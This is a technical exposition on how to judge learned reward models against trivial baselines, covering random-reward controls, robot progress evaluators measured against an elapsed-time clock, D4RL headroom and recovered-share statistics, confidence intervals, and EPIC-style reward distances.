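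The result of a random-reward control applies only to the model version tested, so a newer release in the same family needs its own run. OLMo-2-7B needed only 5 billion more tokens, about 0.1% of its pretraining, before random rewards began to produce large gains. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B can complete test problems from memory much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B does, so replacing one with the other would not solve the problem. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and including random-reward baselines as a diagnostic control. Each training run in the original study took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors.

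Problems should be newer than the model's training data, or a program should generate them. If neither is possible, the completion test with partial problems is a check that takes little compute and requires no training. Difficulty also matters because, on very easy or very hard problems, random rewards update the model more often than correct rewards do, which leaves little opportunity to measure the correct reward's value. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, all 16 of its answers are right in 85% of groups, and the correct reward then causes no update, while a coin-flip reward still does.

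The starting model should use the best prompt its developers can find, and so should the training runs for every reward. Otherwise, a gain from undoing the effect of a bad template can be mistaken for a benefit of the reward. Scoring the stored answers with a second program, as Lyu did, shows without further training whether the gain depends on where the answer appears. The random-reward run should also stop at a step chosen in advance, because stopping when the test score peaks uses the test answers to select the model.

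## Robot reward models scored against elapsed time

In all the comparisons so far, researchers trained an agent or a language model on each reward and scored the result, which is slow on real robots. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) studied learned rewards for five robot tasks but trained policies on only three, because doing so for every version of the reward was impractical. Developers of robot reward models therefore often skip the training and check whether the model's outputs on recorded videos follow what happens in them. A constant reward is easy to beat in this test, but it is hard to beat a clock, a single-cue reward that depends only on how much of the video has played.

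### Models that watch a robot and report progress

A vision-language model takes images and text as input. When it serves as a reward model, it receives a written instruction, such as "put the books back", and the video of the robot so far, and it returns a number. What the number means differs from model to model:

- Robometer looks at eight frames spread over the video and estimates progress between 0 and 1.
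- RoboReward grades the attempt from 1 to 5.
- RynnValue predicts how many seconds of work remain.
- TOPReward takes an ordinary vision-language model and uses the probability it assigns to the answer "True" when the prompt states that the robot has completed the task.

Researchers can also ask a general-purpose model, such as GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, for a percentage.

Many of the specialised models learn from recordings of successful demonstrations. The easiest way to label a frame is by its position in the recording, so frame 30 of 100 gets a progress value of 0.3 without human annotation. This is a fair approximation as long as the robot keeps getting closer to its goal. But it also trains the network to score later frames higher, and a network can fit such labels by estimating how long the video has been running.

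*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and describes some attempts to break the link between elapsed time and progress. ReWiND adds reversed videos to its training data, with progress labels that fall over time. GVL shuffles the frames before asking a vision-language model how complete the task is in each one.

### Value-order correlation, Kendall's tau and falling F1

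Value-order correlation (VOC) measures how well a model's predictions for a video agree with the order of the frames. Researchers usually compute it on successful recordings. In the rank version, they sort the predictions from lowest to highest and compare each frame's place in that list with its place in the video. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two places for frame $i$, and none of the $n$ predictions are equal, then

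$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A model whose predictions always rise scores 1, and one whose predictions always fall scores −1.

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. In five frames it reaches for the cup, lifts it, carries it to the shelf, drops it on the table, and puts it on the shelf. The recording ends in success, so it counts towards VOC. The table gives the predictions, as percentages, of three imaginary models, with their scores.

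| Model | Reach | Lift | Carry | Drop | Placed | VOC | Falling F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Detects the drop | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

The third model's predictions have ranks 1, 3, 4, 2 and 5. The differences from the frame order are 0, 1, 1, −2 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so VOC is $1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. The clock gets a perfect score because its predictions keep rising through the drop. The constant's predictions have no order to compare, so its correlation is undefined and is set to zero by convention.

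The F1 columns score the changes between frames. Precision is the share of reported falls that really happened, and recall is the share of real falls that the model reported. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Falling F1 is the F1 score for detecting moments when progress is lost, and rising F1 is the same score for moments when progress is made. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. The elapsed-time baseline predicts four rises, three of which are real, and no falls. Its rising F1 is 0.86 and its falling F1 is 0, so its Macro-F1 is 0.43.

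Kendall's tau compares whole executions instead of frames. For every pair of attempts at the same task, it checks whether the more complete attempt has the higher final prediction:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose three attempts complete 0%, 50% and 100% of a task, and a model scores them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. A baseline that scores each frame by the fraction of the video elapsed gives every attempt a final score of 1, so every pair is tied and tau is zero.

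### The clock on RRM-Bench-1K

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues published RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are ones that policies actually produce. Annotators marked completions, failed attempts and losses, and a program turned these marks into a progress score that drops when the robot undoes something it has achieved.

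The benchmark compares 27 evaluators: 19 specialised models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and a model that chooses between fixed answers. Its VOC is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between predictions and time rather than a rank correlation. In the cup example, this would give 0.69 instead of 0.7. The table shows some of the evaluators, including two general-purpose models that received all the frames of a video in one query.

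| Evaluator | VOC | Tau | Falling F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.474 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 | 0.624 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 | 0.541 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 | 0.553 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 | 0.554 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 | 0.241 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 | 0.596 |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 0.324 | 0.113 | 0.202 | 0.384 |

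Because VOC is defined as agreement with time, no evaluator can exceed the clock's score, and none reaches it. VOC is therefore of little use for ranking good models. RoboReward has a higher VOC than VLAC-Cut, but VLAC-Cut is much better at detecting lost progress. Across the 18 specialised models that Liang and colleagues scored on single camera views, the rank correlation between VOC and falling F1 was only 0.38.

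The clock's Macro-F1 needs some explanation, since it comes from a model that never reports a fall. The benchmark scores changes in progress from one second to the next. Of 17,381 changes, 1,702 are falls, so 90.2% are rises. A predictor that always answers "rising", as a clock does, has a precision of 0.902 and a recall of 1 on rises:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.902 \times 1}{0.902 + 1} \approx 0.949$$

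Averaging this with a falling F1 of zero gives 0.474. Nine of the 18 specialised models score lower. Most of them predict falls that did not happen. The median specialised model predicted a fall in 25% of the cases where progress rose. RoboReward, by contrast, scores low partly because its scale has only five grades. Its output stayed the same for 73% of the changes, and the benchmark counts an unchanged prediction as a miss.

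Even the best models miss most falls. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 74% of the time when it reported a fall, but it detected only 24% of all falls. General-purpose models detected drops better than placements in the wrong spot, which look like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. Liang and colleagues plotted the outputs of nine models for a video in which a robot knocks over a shelf while putting books back. Five models' outputs fell to 0.05 or below, while two ended higher than before the accident.

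Liang and colleagues tested how closely the evaluators' predictions track elapsed time, using the 131 executions in which progress was not steady or the task remained unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, predictions matched elapsed time more closely than actual progress on most of these executions. Robometer's predictions did so on 75% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol's on 39%.

### Playing the recording backwards

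A direct way to detect a reward model that only tracks elapsed time is to make progress and time run in opposite directions. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark with 35 two-armed tasks, does this with a measure called Cycle-VOC. It plays a successful recording forwards and then backwards as one continuous video, so the predictions should rise in the first half and fall in the second. Cycle-VOC is the average of two rank correlations, one between the predictions and rising progress in the forward half, and one between the predictions and falling progress in the backward half. A half with constant predictions scores zero.

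In the cup example, the frames would play in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The clock scores 1 on the forward half and −1 on the reversed half, which averages to zero. The constant also scores zero. The model that detects the drop scores 0.7 on both halves, so it now beats the clock.

A second measure, Memory-VOC, is ordinary VOC on long tasks in which the robot returns to similar-looking scenes after doing more work. To score well, a model has to either remember what has already happened or count the elapsed time. The table shows results on the standard robots for models that had not seen a demonstration of the task.

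| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| TOPReward, 32-billion-parameter version | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Robometer | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

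TOPReward ranks third of 17 models on VOC and fifteenth on Cycle-VOC. If it scored about the same on the forward half of Cycle-VOC as on VOC, it must have scored around −0.43 on the backward half, so its predictions mostly kept rising while the robot undid its work. Its high Memory-VOC score probably has the same cause. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder are the only models above 0.8 on all three measures. The prompt helped GPT-6.1 Sol because it included instructions to keep credit for completed work and lower the estimate when progress was lost.

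Cycle-VOC relies on reversed videos, but a cup slipping out of a gripper doesn't look like a pickup played backwards. Some models, including Robometer, were also trained on reversed videos, so the test resembles their training data. Robometer scores 0.89 on Cycle-VOC but has a falling F1 of only 0.214 on the real failures in RRM-Bench-1K.

RoboValue also contains real errors, and one of its tests measures how accurately a model locates them. The test finds the largest decline in the model's predictions and measures the distance from the start of that decline to the start of the error, as a percentage of the video's length. The clock never declines, so it receives the largest possible distance, which averages 72%. Random numbers do much better, at 32%, because a random point is usually not very far from the start of the error. Twelve of the 17 models tested without demonstrations did worse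 than random numbers. The best, Flora-Rewarder, was off by 25%.

### A clock as the baseline for text tasks

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) includes an elapsed-time baseline. Its tasks are text-based, such as heating a potato in a simulated kitchen or finding a product in an online shop. Its method, StateFactory, uses a language model to turn each description into a list of objects and properties ("potato: hot"), does the same for the goal, and calculates the reward from how similar the two lists are.

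They score rewards by a distance based on the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between predicted and true rewards:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Perfect agreement gives 0, no correlation gives 0.71, and perfect disagreement gives 1. The elapsed-time reward, which Shen and colleagues call the monotonic baseline, assigns $r_t = t/T$ to step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps.

| Reward | Distance (lower is better) |
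|---|---|
| Model trained on all five kinds of task | 0.282 |
| StateFactory, no training | 0.297 |
| Best prompted language model | 0.322 |
| Models trained on one kind of task | 0.476 to 0.597 |
| Clock | 0.540 |
| VLWM-critic, trained on other data | 0.738 |

The elapsed-time baseline beats VLWM-critic and two of the five models trained on a single kind of task. StateFactory's distance is 60% lower than VLWM-critic's and 45% lower than the baseline's. The comparison with the baseline is the better measure of what the method adds.

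The clock does well partly because the true rewards on this benchmark also come from time. Shen and colleagues gave step $t$ of an expert's $T$-step solution the reward $t/T$, so the clock would have had a perfect score on those steps alone. It makes errors because they also added up to three random actions to each expert run and paired each run with a failed one, in which an agent acts at random and the true reward stays at zero.

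### Why a constant is easy to beat and a clock is hard

A constant reward scores zero on VOC, Kendall's tau and F1 because all three give credit for differences between predictions, and its predictions are all the same. In policy training, the environment, the recordings or the algorithm can still lead to a good policy despite a constant reward, but they can't raise its score when the reward model only labels a video.

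A baseline that uses only elapsed time makes different predictions for different frames, and in a successful recording these predictions nearly always change in the right direction. This is because the test videos were chosen to show the robot finishing its task, and in such videos elapsed time closely tracks progress.

The same clock would be useless as a training signal in episodes of fixed length, because its reward depends only on the step number and every policy would earn the same return. A model could therefore have a perfect VOC and still be useless for training a policy.

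RoboValue's overall ranking combines ten measures into a single score, with zero set at roughly the level of random guessing. Liu and colleagues do not rank their controls, but their formula gives about −37 for the constant and −9 for the clock. The clock would rank just above VLAC-2B, a real model that scores −9.5, and far below Flora-Rewarder, which scores 53. On four of the measures that Liu and colleagues report, including the smoothness of the predictions, the clock outscores every model they tested.

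On falling F1, a constant prediction is a harder baseline to beat than elapsed time. Elapsed time scores zero, while a predictor that always answers "falling" would score 0.178 on RRM-Bench-1K, with a precision of 0.098 and a recall of 1. Five of the 18 specialised models score below 0.178.

### Do these scores predict how well a policy will do?

Final scores are a good way to choose among finished attempts. Liang and colleagues ranked all attempts by a model's final score and kept the top tenth. Every attempt that Robometer selected was a complete success, as were 93% of those RoboReward selected, compared with 47% expected from a random selection. RoboReward can thus pick good recordings for a robot to imitate, even though it misses nearly all the falls. A clock could not rank the attempts because it gives them all the same final score.

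Scores can also help an agent choose its next action. Shen and colleagues had a language-model agent propose several actions at each step and used StateFactory to rank them. Success rose from 34% to 56% on household tasks, from 85% to 93% on stacking blocks and from 23% to 35% on science experiments. A reward based only on elapsed time would score all the proposals equally, because they share the same step number, so the agent without StateFactory is a reasonable substitute for that baseline. These gains show that StateFactory's reward is useful, but because only one method was tested, they cannot show that a smaller distance leads to a larger gain.

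Training a policy is a harder test, because training pushes the policy toward any behaviour the reward overrates. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used Robometer to improve an existing robot policy by reinforcement learning. They compared the original reward model with four versions fine-tuned on examples of failure from a person guiding the robot's arm, the policy's own attempts, videos of human hands, and a simulator. Each resulting policy had 20 trials on each of three tasks. The average success rate was 40% with the original reward model and between 60% and 73% with the fine-tuned versions.

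On the hardest task, stacking cups, training with the original Robometer reduced the success rate from 45% to 5%. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues plotted an example in which the model's progress estimate was about 50% before any cup had moved. The same model has a VOC above 0.8 on both RRM-Bench-1K and RoboValue, so a high VOC did not prevent the drop in success.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues conclude that offline scores only loosely predict training results. Their scores, which did not include VOC, measured how well a model ranks whole attempts and separates successes from failures on 250 human-graded recordings. In one puzzling case, a pouring task, the model version trained on simulated failures made much the same predictions as the original in the plotted example but led to 60% success, compared with 35% for the original. With 20 trials each, that is 12 successes against 7, a gap that chance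 could easily produce.

The experiment also lacks a trivial-reward run. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues combined each learned reward with a person's verdict on whether the attempt had succeeded, but did not train any policy on that verdict alone. The fine-tuned rewards were better than the original reward on average, but some or all of the improvement over the untrained policy could have come from the human verdicts.

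## How large a margin over a trivial reward is enough

A learned reward that beats a trivial one by five points may have captured the task, or the margin may be noise. To tell which, a researcher first needs to know whether a better reward than the trivial one could raise the score on that task, and then how much of that possible gain the learned reward achieves.

### Headroom and recovered share on the D4RL tables

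If $G$, $L$ and $T$ are the average scores with the true, learned and best trivial rewards, the headroom $H$ and the recovered share $q$ are, as before,

$$H = G - T, \qquad q = \frac{L - T}{G - T}$$

After their audit of D4RL, Shin and colleagues tested five learned rewards on each dataset. These differed in how the algorithm estimated its own uncertainty and chose which clips to compare. The published scores use a scale on which a random policy gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100. The audit's trivial-reward scores convert easily to the same scale. For zero reward on halfcheetah-random, the result is

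$$100 \times \frac{-48.3 + 285.8}{11.0 + 285.8} \approx 80.0$$

The table gives the lowest and highest of the five learned rewards on each dataset.

| Dataset | Best trivial reward | Learned rewards | Headroom | Recovered share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | −11.5 | 44.4 to 86.4 | 111.5 | 50 to 88 |
| maze2d-umaze | 12.8 | 61.3 to 93.5 | 87.2 | 56 to 93 |
| halfcheetah-random | 80.0 | 84.4 to 113.7 | 20.0 | 22 to 169 |
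| halfcheetah-medium | 97.5 | 94.4 to 103.0 | 2.5 | −120 to 218 |
| hopper-medium | 103.6 | 89.4 to 93.6 | −3.6 | none |

On maze2d-umaze, a score of 93.5 is a large gain, because trivial rewards get an agent only about an eighth of the way from the random policy's score to the true-reward score. On halfcheetah-random, a learned reward that scored 84.4 closed about a fifth of the gap between the trivial score and the true-reward score, and one that scored 96.1 closed about four-fifths, though both would look close to perfect without the trivial score for comparison.

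Even the better of those two results means little in practice, because the agent trained on the true reward did not learn to run either.

On halfcheetah-medium, agents trained on the two trivial rewards scored 95.5 and 97.5, so small differences between agents produce recovered shares from −120% to 218%. These results don't show whether any of the five rewards captured the task. The problem is worse on hopper-medium, where an agent trained on a trivial reward outscored the one trained on the true reward, making the headroom negative. The formula would then give the lowest-scoring learned reward the highest share, 395%. Researchers should not report a recovered share when the headroom is zero or negative.

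Averaging shares across datasets lets the least informative datasets, those with little headroom, dominate the average. For one of the five learned rewards, whose comparisons were chosen by ensemble disagreement, the shares on the first four datasets in the table are 88%, 93%, 169% and 218%, which average 142%. Dividing the total gain by the total headroom gives 98%, because datasets with little headroom then have little weight.

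When the six participants in the user study supplied the comparisons for maze2d-medium, the best method reached a raw score of 122.6, against 134.6 with the true reward and 34.5 with zero reward. It recovered 88% of the gap between zero reward and the true reward, the same share as with scripted answers.

### The 20% cut-off and the bias estimate

The audit's 20% cut-off applies to the gap between the true reward and the strongest alternative. If a random policy has the lowest score, a dataset passes only when the best trivial reward scores below 80 on the scale above. Shin and colleagues chose 20% to leave their method enough room to improve on uninformative rewards. The cut-off does not depend on how much scores vary between runs, so a dataset can pass even if it cannot separate a good reward from a bad one.

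Li and colleagues instead start their bias estimate from the weakest wrong-reward result, so it can lead to quite different conclusions. The table shows results for four algorithms on halfcheetah-random, on the D4RL scale, with the expert's 100 as the best possible score.

| Algorithm | True reward | Best trivial reward | Headroom | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 30.7 | 1.0 | 29.7 | 0.95 |
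| IQL | 18.6 | 2.0 | 16.6 | 1.02 |
| ATAC | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.02 |
| Decision transformer | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.02 |

The estimated bias is low for every algorithm, which correctly indicates that these recordings do not produce good behaviour by themselves. But only CQL and IQL can show whether a learned reward is useful. ATAC and the decision transformer learn almost nothing even from the true reward, so a researcher who tried only those two would wrongly conclude that the reward makes no difference on this dataset.

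Researchers should judge a learned reward by comparing it with the strongest trivial reward, using the algorithm that will train on the learned one. The bias estimate, which uses the weakest trivial-reward result, is better for describing a dataset to future users, who may want to know how an agent would behave if the reward were badly wrong.

### Why three training runs are few

The same algorithm can produce very different agents from the same data and reward, depending on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. In the tests by Li and colleagues, PSPI with random rewards on hopper-medium-expert had one of the widest spreads, with a standard error of 9.4 for the average of ten runs. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so single runs had a standard deviation of about 30.

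With ten runs, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 21 points either side of the average. With three runs and the same standard deviation, it would extend about 74 points, partly because the average covers fewer runs and partly because three runs give a less reliable estimate of the standard deviation.

A small headroom is enough if the runs agree closely. On halfcheetah-medium, ATAC's average scores with the true reward and with zero reward each had a standard error of only 0.1, so the headroom is 8.1 points, plus or minus about 0.3. A version of CQL with a deeper network had a slightly larger headroom of 9.5 points on halfcheetah-medium-replay, but the interval runs from about −2 to 21. A researcher could measure a recovered share on the first dataset but can't be sure that the second has any headroom.

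Nobody can calculate such intervals for the audit, because it gives no measure of spread. In an appendix, Shin and colleagues repeat the learned-reward results using the interquartile mean, which they take from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* by Agarwal and colleagues (2021). It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so that one freak run has less influence. For three runs with scores $R_1 < R_2 < R_3$, the formula is

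$$\frac{0.25R_1 + R_2 + 0.25R_3}{1.5}$$

This is the midpoint between the mean and the median, so an outlier run still has half the influence it would have on the mean.

Some results change a lot. With randomly chosen comparisons, the score falls from 111.4 to 63.7 on halfcheetah-medium-expert and rises from 71.6 to 90.6 on maze2d-medium. But the two sets of figures probably don't share a scale. If they did, one reward's rise from 105.0 to 138.5 on kitchen-complete would require a middle score of 172 and a lowest score below zero, and the kitchen tasks have no negative scores. The true-reward score that defines 100 may also have changed. The appendix gives no interquartile means for trivial rewards, so the recovered shares can't be recalculated.

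Zhou and Biyik used 12 seeds and bootstrap intervals to compare how well reward models predict preferences, but only five seeds for the policies trained on those models. Policy training takes longer, but the headroom is calculated from its results.

### An interval for the recovered share

A recovered share is a ratio, so errors in the headroom affect it as well as errors in the learned-reward score. If the three averages have independent standard errors of the same size $s$, and $s$ is small compared with $H$, the standard error of the share is approximately

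$$\frac{s}{H}\sqrt{1 + (1-q)^2 + q^2}$$

Suppose the share is 50% and each average has a standard error of 2 points. With a headroom of 80 points, the share's standard error is 3 percentage points. It rises to 12 percentage points with a headroom of 20, and to 61 with a headroom of 4.

Using the same seeds for all three rewards can reduce the uncertainty. Each seed then gives three runs with the same starting weights and data order, and the researcher compares the scores of those three runs. The invented data below show the percentage of trials in which a simulated cart reaches its charging dock.

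| Seed | Trivial | Learned | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 70 | 88 |
| 2 | 44 | 66 | 92 |
| 3 | 41 | 75 | 90 |
| 4 | 35 | 63 | 86 |
| 5 | 42 | 76 | 94 |
| Average | 40 | 70 | 90 |

The headroom is 50 points and the recovered share is 30/50, or 60%. In these data, seeds that score well with one reward tend to score well with the others, so pairing runs by seed lowers the standard error of the headroom from 2.1 to 0.7. In real training, small differences between runs can grow until runs with the same seed have little in common, and then pairing does not help.

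Fieller's method, a standard way to find an interval for a ratio, tests every possible share $q$ against the data. For each seed $i$, calculate

$$d_i = (L_i - T_i) - q\,(G_i - T_i)$$

If $q$ is the true share, these values should average about zero. For $q = 0.5$ they are 7, −2, 9.5, 2.5 and 8, with an average of 5.0 and a standard error of 2.1. With five runs, the 95% interval includes each $q$ for which the average is within 2.776 standard errors of zero. For $q = 0.5$ that limit is 5.8 points, so 50% is plausible. For $q = 0.45$ the average is 7.5 and the limit is 5.9, so 45% is too low. Solving for the values of $q$ at the limit gives an interval from 48% to 71%.

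The bootstrap is a common alternative that does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. It draws five seeds at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the share from the drawn seeds. After many draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Five seeds allow only 3,125 possible draws, and going through all of them gives an interval from 52% to 67%. This is narrower than Fieller's interval, probably because the bootstrap understates uncertainty when there are few runs.

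With three runs, the bootstrap is almost useless. The chance of drawing the lowest run all three times is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. The interval for an average score therefore spans the lowest run to the highest. But all three runs fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so for a symmetric distribution this nominal 95% interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

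If every true-reward score in the table were 45 points lower and every learned-reward score 27 points lower, the averages would be 40, 43 and 45, and the share would still be 60%. The differences between runs would not change either, but the intervals would be much wider.

| Headroom | Recovered share (%) | Fieller's interval (%) | Bootstrap interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 48 to 71 | 52 to 67 |
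| 5 | 60 | −89 to 165 | −32 to 124 |

The smaller headroom, 5 ± 2 points, is clearly above zero. The share is still unusable because the learned-reward runs vary too much relative to those 5 points.

No fixed number of points is enough. The headroom and the lead over the trivial reward should both have intervals that exclude zero, and the interval for the share of headroom recovered should have a lower end at least as high as the share the researcher wants to claim. The first version of the cart data supports a claim that the learned reward recovers at least two-fifths of the headroom, while the second supports no claim about the learned reward.

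Each run should also repeat the whole procedure, including fitting the reward. If a researcher fits one reward and trains ten policies on it, the confidence interval applies only to that reward. It doesn't account for the possibility that a reward fitted to different comparisons would perform much worse.

### How tuning changes the headroom

An algorithm's best settings, such as how strongly it avoids unfamiliar actions, can depend on the reward. For ATAC on halfcheetah-medium, the best value of its main setting was 1 with the true reward and 100 with zero reward. If a researcher tunes the algorithm for the true or learned reward and reuses those settings for the trivial run, the trivial run may score poorly, which would make both the headroom and the learned reward's lead look too large.

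Li and colleagues avoided this by tuning separately for each reward. They also used new seeds for the final runs, which matters because the best result from tuning is partly luck.

An unsuitable network can also hide the value of the true reward, though people don't usually think of network design as tuning. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, standard CQL had a headroom of −6.0. When Li and colleagues added a third hidden layer and changed how the network represents actions, CQL scored 88.0 with the true reward and 80.0 with the best trivial one, a headroom of 8.0.

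Picking the best of several rewards also biases its score upward. If five learned rewards are equally good, the highest of their average scores will be about 1.2 standard errors too high, compared with about 0.6 for two equally good trivial rewards. A study that compares the best of five learned rewards with the best of two trivial ones therefore gives the learned rewards a small advantage. Rerunning each group's winner on new seeds removes this advantage.

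### What a large margin leaves open

A large and reliable margin is good evidence that the learned reward contains information about the task, but weaker evidence that the reward is correct. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move goes where the agent intends, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so an agent trained on one would recover 100% of the headroom under the other. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policy under Cliff takes a longer route to avoid a large penalty, while the optimal policy under Path does not take that detour.

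A reward can also fail when a new agent optimises it from scratch. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a policy and a reward together. Gleave and colleagues tested it on a maze where a point has to get around a wall. The policies trained alongside two such rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were reasonable for the behaviour they had been fitted to, but new agents tried other behaviour during training.

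A recovered share of 90% describes the behaviour that one algorithm found with one amount of training, and it may not hold if a researcher uses a better algorithm or trains for longer. More optimisation can lead the policy to states where the learned reward is too high, and the true score may then fall even as the learned reward rises. Measuring the share at several lengths of training would show whether the true score has begun to fall, but it could not rule out a later collapse.

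### Comparing reward functions directly

Researchers can also compare a learned reward with the true one without training a policy. The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, from Gleave and colleagues, does this in two steps. The first removes differences that never affect which policy is best. One such difference is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The additions cancel along any route, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. To remove shaping, EPIC replaces the reward $R(s,a,s')$ by

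$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $A$ is a randomly chosen action and $S$ and $S'$ are randomly chosen states. The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and turns it into the same distance that Shen and colleagues used for text tasks, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

For a constant reward $c$, the converted value is $c + \gamma c - c - \gamma c = 0$ at every step, the same as for a zero reward. Correlation is undefined when either quantity is constant, so the EPIC distance between a constant reward and any other reward is also undefined. Random noise varies, so it is the natural trivial baseline for EPIC. In a large environment, its correlation with the true reward is close to zero, which gives a distance of about 0.71.

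The table applies it to the maze experiment. Two columns give the distance from the true reward, one measured on transitions from random actions and the other on transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. The other columns give the returns of new policies in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, averaged over nine seeds.

| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
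|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The adversarial reward based on states and actions is further from the true reward than noise would be. Its correlation with the true reward on the mixture is about −0.6, although the policy trained alongside it did well. A researcher could have found this negative correlation without training new policies, and a rough EPIC calculation took 17 seconds on a simpler task.

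Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to produce misleading results on such tests. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited state, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Random actions seldom lead there, so the distance looks tiny, but an agent trained on Mirage fails. The mixture of behaviour reveals the problem because it covers more of the maze. EPIC's result therefore depends on which transitions are used, much as a trained policy depends on its environment.

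Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much true return an agent loses by optimising the learned reward:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the true reward, and $K$ is at least 1 and grows when the chosen transitions poorly match those the optimal policies would visit. The bound is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can lose more than 200 points, but even with $K = 1$ the bound is below 200 only when the distance is under 0.125.

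Later methods address other weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's random combinations of states include transitions unlike any in the learned reward's training data, so the learned reward may be inaccurate on them. It proposes an alternative that uses the environment's actual transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with data that contain only a few of the possible transitions.

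In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) develop a family of distances that bound the worst-case loss from above and below. They prove that EPIC does neither under their definition of loss, which covers all pairs of policies rather than only optimal ones. Their method converts each reward to a standard form and divides it by its norm, except that a trivial reward, whose standard form is zero, stays at zero. If the same norm is used to measure the final distance, a constant reward is 1 away from every informative reward, and opposite rewards are 2 apart. A learned reward more than 1 away from the true reward is then further from it than a constant is.

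These distances count a constant reward as uninformative because they are based on the assumption that rewards continue forever. On Hopper, the reward stops when the robot falls, so an agent trained on a positive constant learns to stay upright. The distance can reflect this only if the comparison includes the steps after the fall, with a reward of zero. The reward then differs between standing and fallen states, so it is no longer constant.

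Like the headroom, all of these comparisons require the true reward or a trusted substitute. They also leave out the algorithm and the dataset, so they can't show whether an agent trained on a given dataset would use the reward at all. A small distance and a recovered share near zero would suggest that the reward is good but the dataset or the algorithm is a poor test of it. If the share is high but the distance is large, the reward was probably good enough for the behaviour in the test but may fail in a different environment.
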